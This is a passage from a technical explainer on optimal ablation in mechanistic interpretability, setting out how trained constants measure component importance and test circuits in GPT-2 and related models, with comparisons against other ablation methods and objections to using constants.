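where $g_s$ is the slope of the loss at the original activation and $h_s$ is its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The formula gives more weight to inputs where small changes to the activation do more harm. With Li and Janson's loss, every slope is zero because the original activation already gives the lowest possible loss. The approximation is then a weighted mean, and it equals the ordinary mean if the curvature is the same on every input.

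The formula is reliable only for small changes, and an ablation can make large ones. In the squaring example, the curvature is 0 at an activation of 0 and 32 at an activation of 2. The formula therefore gives a constant of 2, whose loss of 8 is worse than the mean's loss of 5.

Asiaee found a similar problem when replacing units in the last block of an image classifier with 84.6% accuracy. Before retraining, accuracy was 72 to 76% with the curvature-based constants, but 83 to 85% with two methods that insert means. These methods also select different units to replace, and the curvature-based constants approximate the loss on correct labels, so the choice of constant may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result is a good reason to minimize the actual loss instead of a local approximation.

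### Finding the constant

Li and Janson find the constant with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training a network's weights, but they keep the weights fixed and change only the constant. They start with the mean activation, which they estimate from 20,000 prompts in the single-component experiments. They then run the network on a small batch of prompts with the constant in place, calculate how a small change in each of its coordinates would affect the loss, and adjust the constant to reduce the loss. Repeating this many times gives an approximation $\hat a$ to the optimal constant.

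A transformer component produces a vector at every token position, so the method also has to specify which positions share a constant. When Li and Janson test single components on IOI, they use a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt, and one constant for all later positions. Few prompts reach the last positions, and a mean taken from a single long prompt would identify that prompt.

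Li and Janson leave the first position unchanged because it always contains the same padding token. Its activation is therefore identical on every input and carries no information about any of them. Attention heads also often read from this position when no other token is especially relevant, so Li and Janson treat it as part of the network's structure.

For circuits, optimal ablation uses one constant for all the other positions and starts it at the mean over positions after the ninth. This makes the method easier to apply to ordinary text, because a shared constant doesn't require aligned prompts. Counterfactual ablation works best when two prompts match token by token, but adding "not" to "Paris is a city" shifts every word after it.

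Sharing a constant across positions weakens the formal guarantee, because the proof allows the replacement to be any activation, including one that differs between positions. Mean ablation with a separate mean for each position could therefore, in principle, do better than the best shared constant. But Li and Janson report that the shared constant beats the position-specific versions of other methods by a large margin.

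Li and Janson also restrict what the constant can add to the network's running vector. An attention head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, which a fixed matrix converts into a contribution to the 768-number running vector. They choose the constant before this conversion. If they chose all 768 numbers freely, the constant could add a vector that the head can never produce. The restriction also leaves fewer numbers to train. One constant for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs requires $144 \times 64 + 12 \times 768 = 18{,}432$ numbers, compared with 119,808 if every constant had 768.

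### Constants for a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it at once, so they need many constants that work well together. Suppose two components are always equal, both being +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and the network multiplies them. The output is always 1. If we replace only the first component with a constant $c$, the output becomes $c$ or $-c$, and the average squared error is

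$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(c - 1)^2 + (-c - 1)^2\bigr] = c^2 + 1.$$

The best constant is 0, with a loss of 1, and the same is true if we replace only the second component. Replacing both components with 0 gives an output of 0 and again a loss of 1. But if we choose the constants together, we can set both to 1 and reproduce the output perfectly. The best constant for one component therefore depends on whether the other is in the circuit.

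Asiaee encountered this problem in a small image classifier. Constants fitted to each unit separately worked poorly together because the fitting ignored interactions between units. Refitting them together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. With half the units in one layer replaced, the network with refitted constants matched the original's answers on 58% of interchange interventions, compared with 68% for a method that inserts means.

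Joint training makes optimal ablation hard to combine with some circuit searches. Each candidate circuit has its own optimal constants, so ACDC would have to retrain them for every edge it considered. Li and Janson's graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

Li and Janson instead use uniform gradient sampling, which trains the constants and selects the circuit at the same time. The method learns a probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. During training it keeps some edges intact, ablates others, and gives the rest a random mixture of the original activation and the constant. The mixtures help it estimate how useful each edge is, but it updates the constants only through fully ablated edges, because the best constant for a mixture may be wrong for a full replacement. In the squaring example, the best constant is about 1.41 for a full replacement but about 1.80 for an equal mixture.

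All of a component's ablated outgoing edges share one constant. Giving each edge its own constant would add many more parameters to train and might increase what the network can compute, although those constants wouldn't carry information about the input either. Sharing one constant also makes ablating all of a component's outgoing edges the same as ablating the component itself.

After the search, Li and Janson discard the constants and train new ones for the finished circuit, starting from the means and training for 10,000 batches. They train constants the same way for circuits found by other search methods, so that a search that has already trained its constants has no advantage in the comparison.

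For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained the constants in advance because joint training took too much computation. They trained them to minimize the loss on the task's correct answers, then used them in a search that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. The resulting circuits scored about as well as those found with mean ablation. This is weak evidence about how well joint training would work, since the constants were optimal neither for the final circuits nor for Li and Janson's loss.

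Even joint training may not find the true minimum, because gradient descent can stop at a constant that is not the best one overall. In the example with two multiplied components, both means are 0. Changing either constant alone leaves the output at 0, so the slope is zero in both directions and gradient descent that starts at the means never moves. The resulting gap would be 1, although the true minimum is 0.

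Training may not find the best constant, so apart from sampling error, the loss gap with a trained constant is an upper bound on the optimal gap and may overstate a component's importance. Subtracting it from the gap of another total ablation gives a lower bound on how much that ablation exceeds the optimum. If resampling has a gap of 8 and a trained constant has a gap of 5, resampling exceeds the optimum by at least 3.

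## How much the optimal constant changes measured importance

Li and Janson tested how much the choice of constant matters by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs separately on IOI prompts. They compared optimal ablation with zero, mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, and with counterfactual mean ablation, which inserts a component's average activation over prompts with random names.

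| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

The gaps are KL divergences from the intact model's output. If the intact model gave one name a probability of 70% and another 30%, a gap of 0.0035 would correspond to the first probability dropping from 70% to about 66%, and a gap of 0.0405 would correspond to it dropping from 70% to about 56%.

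For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation is less than a fifth of the gap under resampling. If Li and Janson are right that the excess comes from spoofing, then spoofing accounts for over four fifths of that component's importance under resampling.

Switching from mean ablation to optimal ablation shrinks some components' gaps by a larger factor than others. This matters because researchers mostly use the gaps to compare components. The average optimal gap is 9% of the average mean-ablation gap, while the median ratio for individual components is 33%. Components with large gaps count for more in the averages, so the ones that look most important under mean ablation tend to lose the largest share of their measured importance.

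The contrast is even sharper with counterfactual ablation, where the median ratio is 88.9% but the average optimal gap is only 12% of the average counterfactual gap. The half of the components with ratios of at least 88.9% can therefore account for no more than about 13% of the total counterfactual gap. This means the two methods give similar gaps for many components but very different gaps for a minority that appear very important under counterfactual ablation.

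### Agreement with counterfactual ablation

Optimal ablation has the smallest gap of any total ablation by definition, so its smaller gaps can't show that it measures importance better. Testing that requires a standard that doesn't favor small gaps. Li and Janson use the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider perhaps the best earlier estimate of the damage from deletion, at least on tasks like IOI.

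By this standard, optimal ablation does best, with a rank correlation of 0.907, while the other methods reach at most 0.833. A rough calculation that treats the 156 components as independent gives 95% intervals of 0.87 to 0.93 for optimal ablation and 0.77 to 0.87 for resampling, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the result comes from one task and one model, and a rank correlation doesn't reflect the large differences in the size of the measured importance.

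Counterfactual ablation is also a questionable standard. Li and Janson argue that it leaves some information in place and still causes some spoofing. The worse these problems are, the less meaningful it is for another method's results to agree with it.

### Circuits under different replacements

The differences accumulate when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit. Li and Janson used uniform gradient sampling to search for IOI circuits under each of four ablation methods, then compared the best circuits of each size. At 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. Optimal ablation's advantage was larger for smaller circuits.

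The 32% is the only informative figure, because the proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson reason that a counterfactual activation removes no more information than a constant does, so its extra loss must come from spoofing. But they train the constants for each circuit, so part of the 32% could come from the constants compensating for something the circuit lacks.

They found the same ordering on Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. But the result seems to depend on thorough training. In a separate test with 200 training batches instead of 10,000, the optimized Greater-Than circuit had a gap of 0.029 with trained constants and 0.021 with counterfactual activations.

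The search algorithm also improves circuits when no constants are trained. Under counterfactual ablation, uniform gradient sampling found an IOI circuit with 385 edges and a gap of 0.220, 48% lower than the gap of ACDC's best circuit of similar size.

### Circuits that people found by hand

Li and Janson also compare against circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand for both tasks. Under optimal ablation, the manual circuit's gap is about 1.4 times that of the best circuit of the same size on IOI, and about 1.7 times on Greater-Than. Under the other three replacements, the search finds circuits that have fewer edges than the manual circuit and still beat it. The manual circuit's gap is more than six times theirs on IOI, and between three and just over six times theirs on Greater-Than.

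Li and Janson argue that people built the manual circuits from a detailed understanding of the model, so these circuits probably include the important components. If so, when a measure rates them far below automatically found circuits, the gap is probably due to spoofing. An automatic search can avoid replacing edges when the replacement happens to do damage, but people looking for a mechanism have no reason to select edges that way.

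The argument only requires the manual circuits to be good for their size, not complete. Variengien's best guess was that the IOI circuit is good for its size, even though the circuit did poorly when he tested it with causal scrubbing. But a lenient measure could produce the same result if trained constants make up for whatever a manual circuit leaves out.

### The control with random circuits

Li and Janson compared optimized circuits with random ones of similar size to check whether constants could produce the behaviour by themselves. The circuits had 400 to 500 edges for IOI and 200 to 300 for Greater-Than. Because training takes a lot of compute, they trained the constants for only 200 batches.

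| Task and replacement | Average gap, random circuits | Gap, optimized circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 17 |
| IOI, resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 3.7 |
| IOI, counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 22 |
| IOI, optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 15 |
| Greater-Than, mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 31 |
| Greater-Than, resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 38 |
| Greater-Than, counterfactual | 1.785 | 0.021 | 85 |
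| Greater-Than, optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 | 31 |

Random circuits look better with trained constants than with the other replacements, but still much worse than optimized circuits. In a smaller test, training the constants further didn't help the random circuits much.

Li and Janson emphasize that the optimized IOI circuit lies about 100 standard deviations below the random average under optimal ablation, a wider separation than under any other replacement, but they add that differences between such large numbers may not mean much. The separation is wide partly because random circuits vary so little under optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation separates the two kinds of circuit best on both tasks when separation is measured by the ratio of the gaps.

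The control makes it very unlikely that constants alone can do the task. This is expected for IOI, since a constant can't carry the names in a particular prompt. A random circuit with around 1% of the edges probably has no working route for the names either, so the control provides little evidence about a circuit that contains most of the right mechanism but lacks one part. A trained constant would have the best chance of compensating in that kind of circuit. Removing known parts from a good circuit would test this more directly.

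### Factual recall and early predictions

Li and Janson also applied their method to causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find the parts of a language model that recall facts. For example, GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". Causal tracing corrupts the tokens that name the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, then restores some components' original activations and measures what share of the lost probability of "Paris" returns.

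The original method corrupts the subject by adding random noise. Li and Janson instead replace its token embeddings with a trained constant. On held-out prompts, the correct answer's average probability fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. The larger drop with the constant is consistent with noise only partially ablating the subject.

At the last token, restoring five consecutive attention layers recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. Li and Janson train the constant to minimize the probability still missing after the restoration, which partly explains the higher peak. The low values elsewhere are more convincing, because the training favours high recovery there too. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, recovery averaged only 1.7% with the constant, against 7.0% with noise.

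The replacement also affects Meng and colleagues' conclusion that the subject's last token is a uniquely important early site for the MLPs. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at that token alone recovered 19.3%, more than half of the 33.8% from restoring them at all the subject's tokens. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%, so the earlier tokens seem to matter more than the results with noise suggested. But nobody knows where the facts are actually located, so the test can't show which method is right. Li and Janson leave open whether better localization would help with practical tasks such as editing what a model knows.

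Li and Janson also used optimal ablation to predict a model's final output from its state partway through the layers. The existing method, the tuned lens, trains a linear map from the intermediate state to the final one. They instead keep the rest of the network and replace the later attention layers' outputs at the last token with trained constants, so that token receives no more information from earlier ones.

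In GPT-2 XL, the prediction loss of the method that uses optimal constants fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens's loss never fell that low. After changes to the intermediate state, the method's predictions also matched the changes in the model's own output more closely than the tuned lens's did. These results are some evidence that the constants preserve the network's normal computation. But the tuned lens is a different kind of tool, so the comparison doesn't show that other constants, such as means, would have done worse.

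### The MIB benchmark

All of these measurements were made in 2024 on models in the GPT-2 family. The 2025 benchmark MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, also tested optimal constants on a newer model and on a network whose true circuit they knew.

They used the constants in edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing each edge by multiplying the change in activation by the slope of the performance measure. They then built circuits of increasing size from the edges with the largest estimated effects. For each circuit, they took the logit differences of the circuit and the full model, subtracted the logit difference with everything ablated from each, and divided the circuit's result by the model's. A ratio of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the model, and their score is the average distance from 1 across all sizes. Random circuits score between 0.72 and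 0.75 in the settings below.

| Test | Mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Known IOI circuit (higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Optimal constants were no better than means for IOI in GPT-2 small, the setting Li and Janson studied most closely. They helped slightly for IOI in Qwen-2.5 and roughly halved the distance on multiple-choice questions. Results on a separate private test set followed the same pattern.

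Counterfactual ablation has an advantage in the first three tests, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated every circuit with counterfactual activations, whichever replacement they had used to find it. The test with a known circuit removes this advantage. They trained a small transformer to perform IOI through a circuit they had specified, then measured the probability that a random edge from that circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it (0.5 is chance level). Counterfactual ablation did slightly worse on this test than both means and optimal constants.

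That slightly weakens the case for using agreement with counterfactual ablation as a standard. The differences are small, and the test may be unreliable. When the benchmark's creators measured each edge's counterfactual effect exactly instead of estimating it from slopes, the score fell to 0.28, well below chance. They suggest that exact measurement may have done worse in general because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples.

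MIB also departed from Li and Janson's recommended use of optimal ablation by using constants fitted in advance to the correct answers. Mueller and colleagues tested uniform gradient sampling only with counterfactual activations, not with trained constants, and it scored 0.03 for IOI on both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. They didn't run optimal ablation on the larger models because it took too long.

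### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

Zhang and colleagues came closer to the recommended procedure in September 2026. For each finished circuit, they trained all the constants together to make the circuit's output match the full model's, until performance on separate prompts stopped improving. They then checked whether the circuit gave the same answer as the model, both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

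The experiments used GPT-2 small on IOI and a four-layer transformer on Docstring, where the model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI test included 884 errors and 10,000 correct answers. Docstring is harder for its model, which got 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts wrong. Besides manual and ACDC circuits, the experiments tested circuits from EAP-IG, a more accurate form of edge attribution patching, and from Edge Pruning, which learns a switch for each edge.

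The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit chose the model's answer:

| Circuit | Means, model right | Means, model wrong | Trained constants, model right | Trained constants, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, manual | 99.5 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| IOI, ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 | 99.7 | 8.1 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 | 99.8 | 44.0 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 | 99.2 | 15.2 |
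| Docstring, manual | 77.1 | 35.8 | 81.6 | 42.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 129 edges | 67.7 | 53.3 | 83.4 | 41.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 52 edges | 74.8 | 37.2 | 78.9 | 39.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 65.6 | 69.4 | 89.9 | 60.0 |

Trained constants increased agreement on correct answers for all eight circuits. Agreement on errors rose for four circuits and fell for the other four. With correct answers and errors weighted by their actual proportions, overall agreement rose by between 3 and 12 percentage points for every Docstring circuit. The IOI circuits had little room to improve on correct answers, and even the best one missed more than half of the errors.

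A circuit that reproduces more of the model's IOI errors doesn't necessarily capture what causes them, because it chooses between only two names. If it agrees with 10% of the model's errors, it picks the correct name on the other 90%, so it can reproduce more errors just by favouring the correct name less often. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a fixed amount to the wrong name's score reproduced at least as many errors as choosing the replacement activations specifically from error prompts.

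A fairer comparison is how much more often the circuit picks the correct name when GPT-2 small does than when it doesn't. A perfect circuit would have a difference of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the causes of errors would have a difference near zero. Zhang and colleagues matched 805 errors with correct answers on which the model was about equally confident, and their results on these prompts give the following differences:

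| IOI circuit | Means | Trained constants |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| ACDC | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| EAP-IG | 24.3 | 38.1 |
| Edge Pruning | 4.1 | 8.1 |

By this measure, trained constants clearly help the EAP-IG circuit, which has 6,498 edges and is by far the largest of the automatically found circuits. They make little difference to the others, which still barely reflect the model's errors.

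Much of the information missing from the manual circuit varies between prompts, so no constant can supply it. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 omitted combinations of attention head and token position, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75% on 26,000 new prompts. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. They tested this larger circuit with mean and resampled activations, not with trained constants.

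Some of the restored heads pass on information about the object in the sentence, which affects how strongly the model avoids the repeated name. When the researchers replaced the information from the original object with information from the word "snack", the circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

The manual circuit lacks these heads but still scores close to the best circuit of its size under optimal ablation, because errors are too rare to affect the average loss much.

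## Where the optimal constant leaves the network off distribution

A small loss gap under optimal ablation means that the network still gives nearly its usual output when a constant replaces a component's activation, but the network may be in a state that no ordinary input produces. The definition requires only that the constant minimize expected loss, so the component may never produce that value, and the value may be inconsistent with the activations of the components that the researcher left alone.

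The constant that minimizes the loss can be a value the component never produces. In the squaring example, the component's activation is always 0 or 2, and inserting either gives a loss of 8. The optimal constants, $\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$, halve that loss. Li and Janson want a constant that is a compromise across many inputs or represents a lack of information, whereas an ordinary activation usually reflects one particular input.

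The restrictions on the constant do little to make it typical. Choosing a head's constant before the conversion to 768 numbers rules out directions in which the head can never write, but still allows unusual sizes and combinations. In the circuit experiments, a component also has the same constant at every position after the first. A head's output normally changes from token to token, so even a value that is natural at one position is unnatural when repeated across the prompt.

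### Three objections to constants

Chan and colleagues gave three reasons for preferring resampling to zero and mean ablation. They wrote before Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation, but their reasons may apply to it too, since it also inserts a constant.

A constant may lie far from every plausible activation. Suppose a module's activation consists of two numbers, and its natural values form a circle of radius 1 centred on $(3, 0)$. The mean is the centre, which is 1 away from every natural value, and zero is at least 2 away. Optimization gives a reason to choose one constant over another, but it doesn't keep the constant near the circle. It can also make the problem worse, because a mean always lies within the region that the natural values enclose, while an optimal constant can lie outside it, as $-\sqrt{2}$ does in the squaring example.

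Chan and colleagues also object that a constant can shift the network's outputs unpredictably. Suppose a module doesn't affect a model's answers on some dataset, but replacing its output with the mean, a value that never occurs naturally, makes later layers raise every answer by 1. If the answers are normally 1 too high, mean ablation increases the squared error from 1 to 4, and the module looks useful. If they are normally 1 too low, the error falls from 1 to 0, and the module looks harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes because it inserts only values that occur on the dataset.

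Optimal ablation avoids them too if the loss compares the ablated output with the model's own output. Any value the module produces on the dataset leaves the answers unchanged, so at least one constant has a gap of zero. But if researchers train the constant on the correct answers, as Mueller and colleagues did for MIB, optimization makes the problem worse. When the model's answers are 1 too low, training favours the unnatural value that raises them, so the irrelevant module looks harmful.

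The remaining objection is that a constant removes variation on which the network may depend. Chan and colleagues illustrate it with the network whose third module takes over when dropout switches off the second. To put numbers on their example, let $s$ be a feature that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The second and third modules both output $s$, and the whole network computes

$$y = m_1 + m_2 + 0.9\,(1 - |m_2|)\,m_3.$$

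On ordinary inputs, $m_2$ is +1 or −1, so the last term is zero and the third module has no effect. If dropout sets $m_2$ to 0, the third module supplies 90% of the missing value. A constant $c$ in place of $m_2$ gives an average squared error of

$$c^2 + (0.9|c| + 0.1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$. The optimal constant therefore coincides with both zero and the mean:

| Treatment of the second module | Average squared error |
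|---|---|
| Zero, mean or optimal constant | 0.01 |
| Best constant if the network had no backup | 1 |
| Resampled activation | 2 |

The middle row measures the damage from losing the information the network normally takes from the second module. Constants understate this damage a hundredfold because they activate the backup. Resampling doubles it by inserting the wrong sign half the time. Under Li and Janson's method, the whole difference of 1.99 between resampling and the optimal constant would count as spoofing, although 0.99 of it is damage that the backup hides.

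The value 0.01 is the right answer if we want to know how well the network could do without the second module. But Chan and colleagues want to explain how the network computes its ordinary outputs, and for that purpose the second module matters and the third doesn't.

Optimization doesn't remove this objection and can make the problem worse. Suppose that only $m_2 = 5$ activated the backup, which then cancelled the added 5 and supplied 90% of the missing value. Zero and mean ablation would not activate it and would give an error of 1. Exact minimization would choose 5 and bring the error back to 0.01. Gradient descent that starts at the mean would probably stay there, so in this case missing the optimum would better reflect the module's normal role.

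Li and Janson doubt that networks contain many dormant mechanisms that could perform a complex task, because such redundancy would waste capacity. Some recent evidence suggests that redundancy is common, at least for single predictions. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) studied a language model with GPT-2 small's architecture, treating each MLP neuron and each channel of an attention head as a separate component. Removing the components that contributed most to a predicted token lowered that token's score by only 42 to 50% of their combined contribution. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different after the removal.

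Oskin also searched for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction on their own. Searches from two different starting points usually found overlapping sets, but about a fifth of the pairs had no components in common. The components in these sets weren't necessarily dormant, and Oskin replaced the other components with zeros, not trained constants. But the results make it harder to assume that a low loss means the network is computing its answer in the usual way.

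### Why Li and Janson reject strict realism

Li and Janson don't claim that their constant keeps the network on distribution. They argue that this is the wrong requirement for a component inside a network, although it makes sense for a model's inputs. In an image, researchers can replace a pixel with a sample from its distribution given the other pixels. That distribution is usually too hard to compute, so they approximate it, for example by conditioning on a patch of nearby pixels or filling the gap with a generative model.

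Inside a network, the other activations almost completely determine the one being replaced, so there is almost no other value to draw. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which all take the same 768 numbers as input. The pre-nonlinearity values of 768 suitably chosen neurons are enough to recover those numbers, and therefore the values of the other 2,304 neurons.

The earlier activations determine the output of a head or MLP. If we replace that output with a different value, whether a mean, a resampled activation or a trained constant, the new value is inconsistent with the earlier activations, which later layers also receive.

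Li and Janson therefore propose judging a replacement by whether it causes spoofing. Unlike a strict requirement that activations be realistic, this standard allows unnatural activations that have the same effect on later computation as the original, and it rejects natural ones that carry false information.

The near-determinism argument shows that some departure is unavoidable, but not that all departures are equally harmful. An activation from a nearly identical prompt is inconsistent with the rest of the network in fewer ways than one from an unrelated prompt. But Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed that closeness to natural activations is a poor guide to whether an intervention works through the normal mechanism. Avoiding spoofing is a better goal, though it is hard to find out how much spoofing a particular constant still causes.

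### What the minimum loss leaves unmeasured

We can write the optimal loss gap as

$$g(a^*) = D + S - C.$$

$D$ is the cost of losing the component's information if the rest of the network hedges as well as possible. $S$ is the cost of the spoofing that remains, and $C$ is the damage that a newly activated mechanism hides. Earlier examples show how different the terms can be:

| Network | D | S | C | Measured gap |
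|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares the activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Turns every constant into 0 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Has a backup module | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If $C$ is zero, the remaining spoofing can't contribute more than the gap, because $D$ is never negative. This bound is useful when the gap is small. The average gap for GPT-2 small's components on IOI was 0.0035, so on that assumption spoofing adds at most 0.0035 to the average. The bound is much less useful when a component's gap is large, since the gap could be mostly deletion or mostly spoofing. Two components with equally large gaps could therefore differ greatly in how much information they supply.

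Separating the terms would require knowing how well the network could hedge. One could estimate this by retraining the later layers to work without the component, but Li and Janson only allow changes to the component's activation. If $C$ isn't zero, even the upper bound fails, because hidden damage can offset spoofing.

### When the constant supplies the answer

Optimal ablation chooses its constants by training on a task, so a constant might contain the task's answer. This is easiest to see when the answer never changes. Suppose every prompt ends with "the United States of", and the model always gives "America" a probability of 95%. If we treat all the other tokens as a single alternative, "America" has a margin of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about 2.94.

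Suppose also that ten components late in the network each recognize the phrase and add 0.294 to this margin. On general text, their average contribution is zero. We now ablate all ten:

| Replacement | Margin for "America" | Probability | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means over general text | 0 | 50% | 0.49 |
| Means over task prompts | 2.94 | 95% | 0 |
| Resampled from task prompts | 2.94 | 95% | 0 |
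| Trained constants | 2.94 | 95% | 0 |

The gap of zero is correct because every prompt in this task has the same answer, so matching the model requires no information about the particular prompt. But the gap doesn't show that these components normally recognize the phrase, or that the model relies on them to produce "America" rather than another token.

Means and resampled activations from the task supply the answer as well as trained constants do, but trained constants can also supply it in ways that never occur naturally. For example, one component could add the whole 2.94, ten times its usual contribution, while the other nine add nothing, and the loss would still be zero. Gao and colleagues avoid tuning their replacements to the answer by taking means over all the model's pretraining data instead of the task's prompts.

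On other tasks, the answer varies, which limits what constants can do alone. If constants block every route from the prompt to the output, the network gives the same probabilities $q$ on every prompt. Under the KL loss, the best possible $q$ is the average $\bar p$ of the intact model's outputs $p_X$, and the expected loss is then

$$H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_X[H(p_X)],$$

where $H$ is entropy. This is the amount of information that the prompt provides about the model's predicted token, and no set of constants can achieve a lower loss alone.

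If the model is always certain and its answers are equally common, this minimum is $\log N$ for $N$ answers. It is 0 for one answer, 0.69 for two and 4.61 for a hundred. With two answers that occur 90% and 10% of the time, it is only 0.33. A circuit on such an unbalanced task can therefore score fairly well with constants that favour the common answer. Reporting this minimum beside a circuit's gap would show how much of the circuit's performance constants alone could account for.

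Oskin made a similar correction when searching for small sets of components that reproduce a prediction. The test kept a few components at the position of the prediction and replaced all the others there with zeros. The model gave the same token on 12% of predictions even when the test kept no components, so Oskin excluded those cases. For the rest, the median set had eight of the model's 46,080 components. Sets of eight chosen at random failed on all 115 predictions.

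The usual controls detect different problems. Testing on held-out prompts reveals constants that fit accidental details of the training prompts. Li and Janson did this in their factual recall experiment, training on 60% of the prompts and testing on the other 40%. A held-out test wouldn't help with "America", because its prompts have the same answer as the training prompts.

Random circuits would expose the problem there, because with trained constants they would also have a gap of zero, showing that the constants can do the task alone. Li and Janson's random IOI circuits had large gaps that varied little, perhaps because most of them had no working path for the names and their constants produced similar guesses. As in that experiment, the control can't rule out constants that make up for a small missing part of an otherwise good circuit.

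Another check is to test the trained constants on prompts with other answers. If the model still predicts "America" after "the United Kingdom of", the constants are supplying a fixed answer. Such errors are more informative than a higher loss on another task, which could occur because the component has a different role there and the constant was optimal only for the original task.

Oskin ran a test of this kind on the small sets of components, keeping each set in a context where the intact model predicts a different token. Only 7% still produced the original token, while 89% produced neither that token nor the new one. This suggests that most of the sets depend on their context and don't simply carry an answer. But these sets work with zeros elsewhere, without help from trained constants, so the result may not hold for circuits under optimal ablation.

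### Holding everything outside a circuit constant

Testing a circuit usually takes the network much further from normal operation than testing one component does. When Li and Janson keep 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, the other 31,491 carry constants. The remaining components then receive inputs that lack most of their usual variation.

The network's normalization steps can distort even the parts that a researcher keeps. Li and Janson describe such a step as dividing the running vector by its length. Suppose the kept part of the vector has length 3, and the part from the components to be ablated has length 4 and is perpendicular to it. The full vector has length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so normalization reduces the kept part's length to $3/5 = 0.6$. Setting the ablated part to zero reduces the full length to 3, so the kept part has length 1 after normalization, two thirds longer than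 before.

Training can reduce this distortion. A constant of length 4 in a direction that later layers ignore would bring the kept part back to 0.6. But a different circuit would need a constant of a different length, and if the ablated part's length varies between prompts, no single constant can restore it on all of them.

Oskin observes more generally that the distance from normal operation depends on which subset a researcher keeps, for reasons unrelated to whether that subset is the real circuit. In one experiment, Oskin traced which components supplied a prediction and kept progressively larger versions of the resulting graph. For Llama-3.2-1B, the results were as follows:

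| Components kept | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|
| 154 | 12% |
| 282 | 12% |
| 588 | 0% |
| 1,724 | 38% |

Oskin argues that a set that really produced the prediction couldn't do worse after gaining more components, and attributes the drop to the unnatural state. A larger set might instead do worse simply because it includes more components that push against the predicted token. Many components do this, and across Oskin's models their opposing contributions had a median of seven times the net contribution.

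A comparison of replacements isolates the effect of the ablated background more clearly, because the components stay the same. Oskin identified the main contributors to each prediction in the GPT-2-style model, then either removed them or kept only them:

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the components changes the prediction | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keeping only the components preserves it | 33% | 5% | 3% |

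The replacement matters little when the rest of the network is intact, but a great deal when nearly the whole network is replaced. Oskin considers the 33% too favorable, because zeros also remove the components that oppose the prediction. Li and Janson's loss penalizes constants that make the predicted token more likely than it is in the intact model, but the constants can still provide whatever support a circuit lacks.

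Training new constants for each circuit lets each one perform as well as it can, but two circuits then run with different constants. A difference between their gaps partly reflects how much constants can help each circuit. Different constants can also give the same loss. In the earlier example where the network multiplies two components that are always both +1 or both −1, the constants $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ both give a perfect output, but only the first pair occurs on ordinary inputs. With many components, there may be many combinations like the second.

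Li and Janson's loss compares only final outputs, so a circuit could pass while its components behave in ways they never normally do. A more demanding test would check whether the kept components still produce their usual activations on each prompt. Oskin's search uses a related check when a set fails to reproduce the prediction. It finds a member that contributes much less than in the intact model and restores the components that supply its input.

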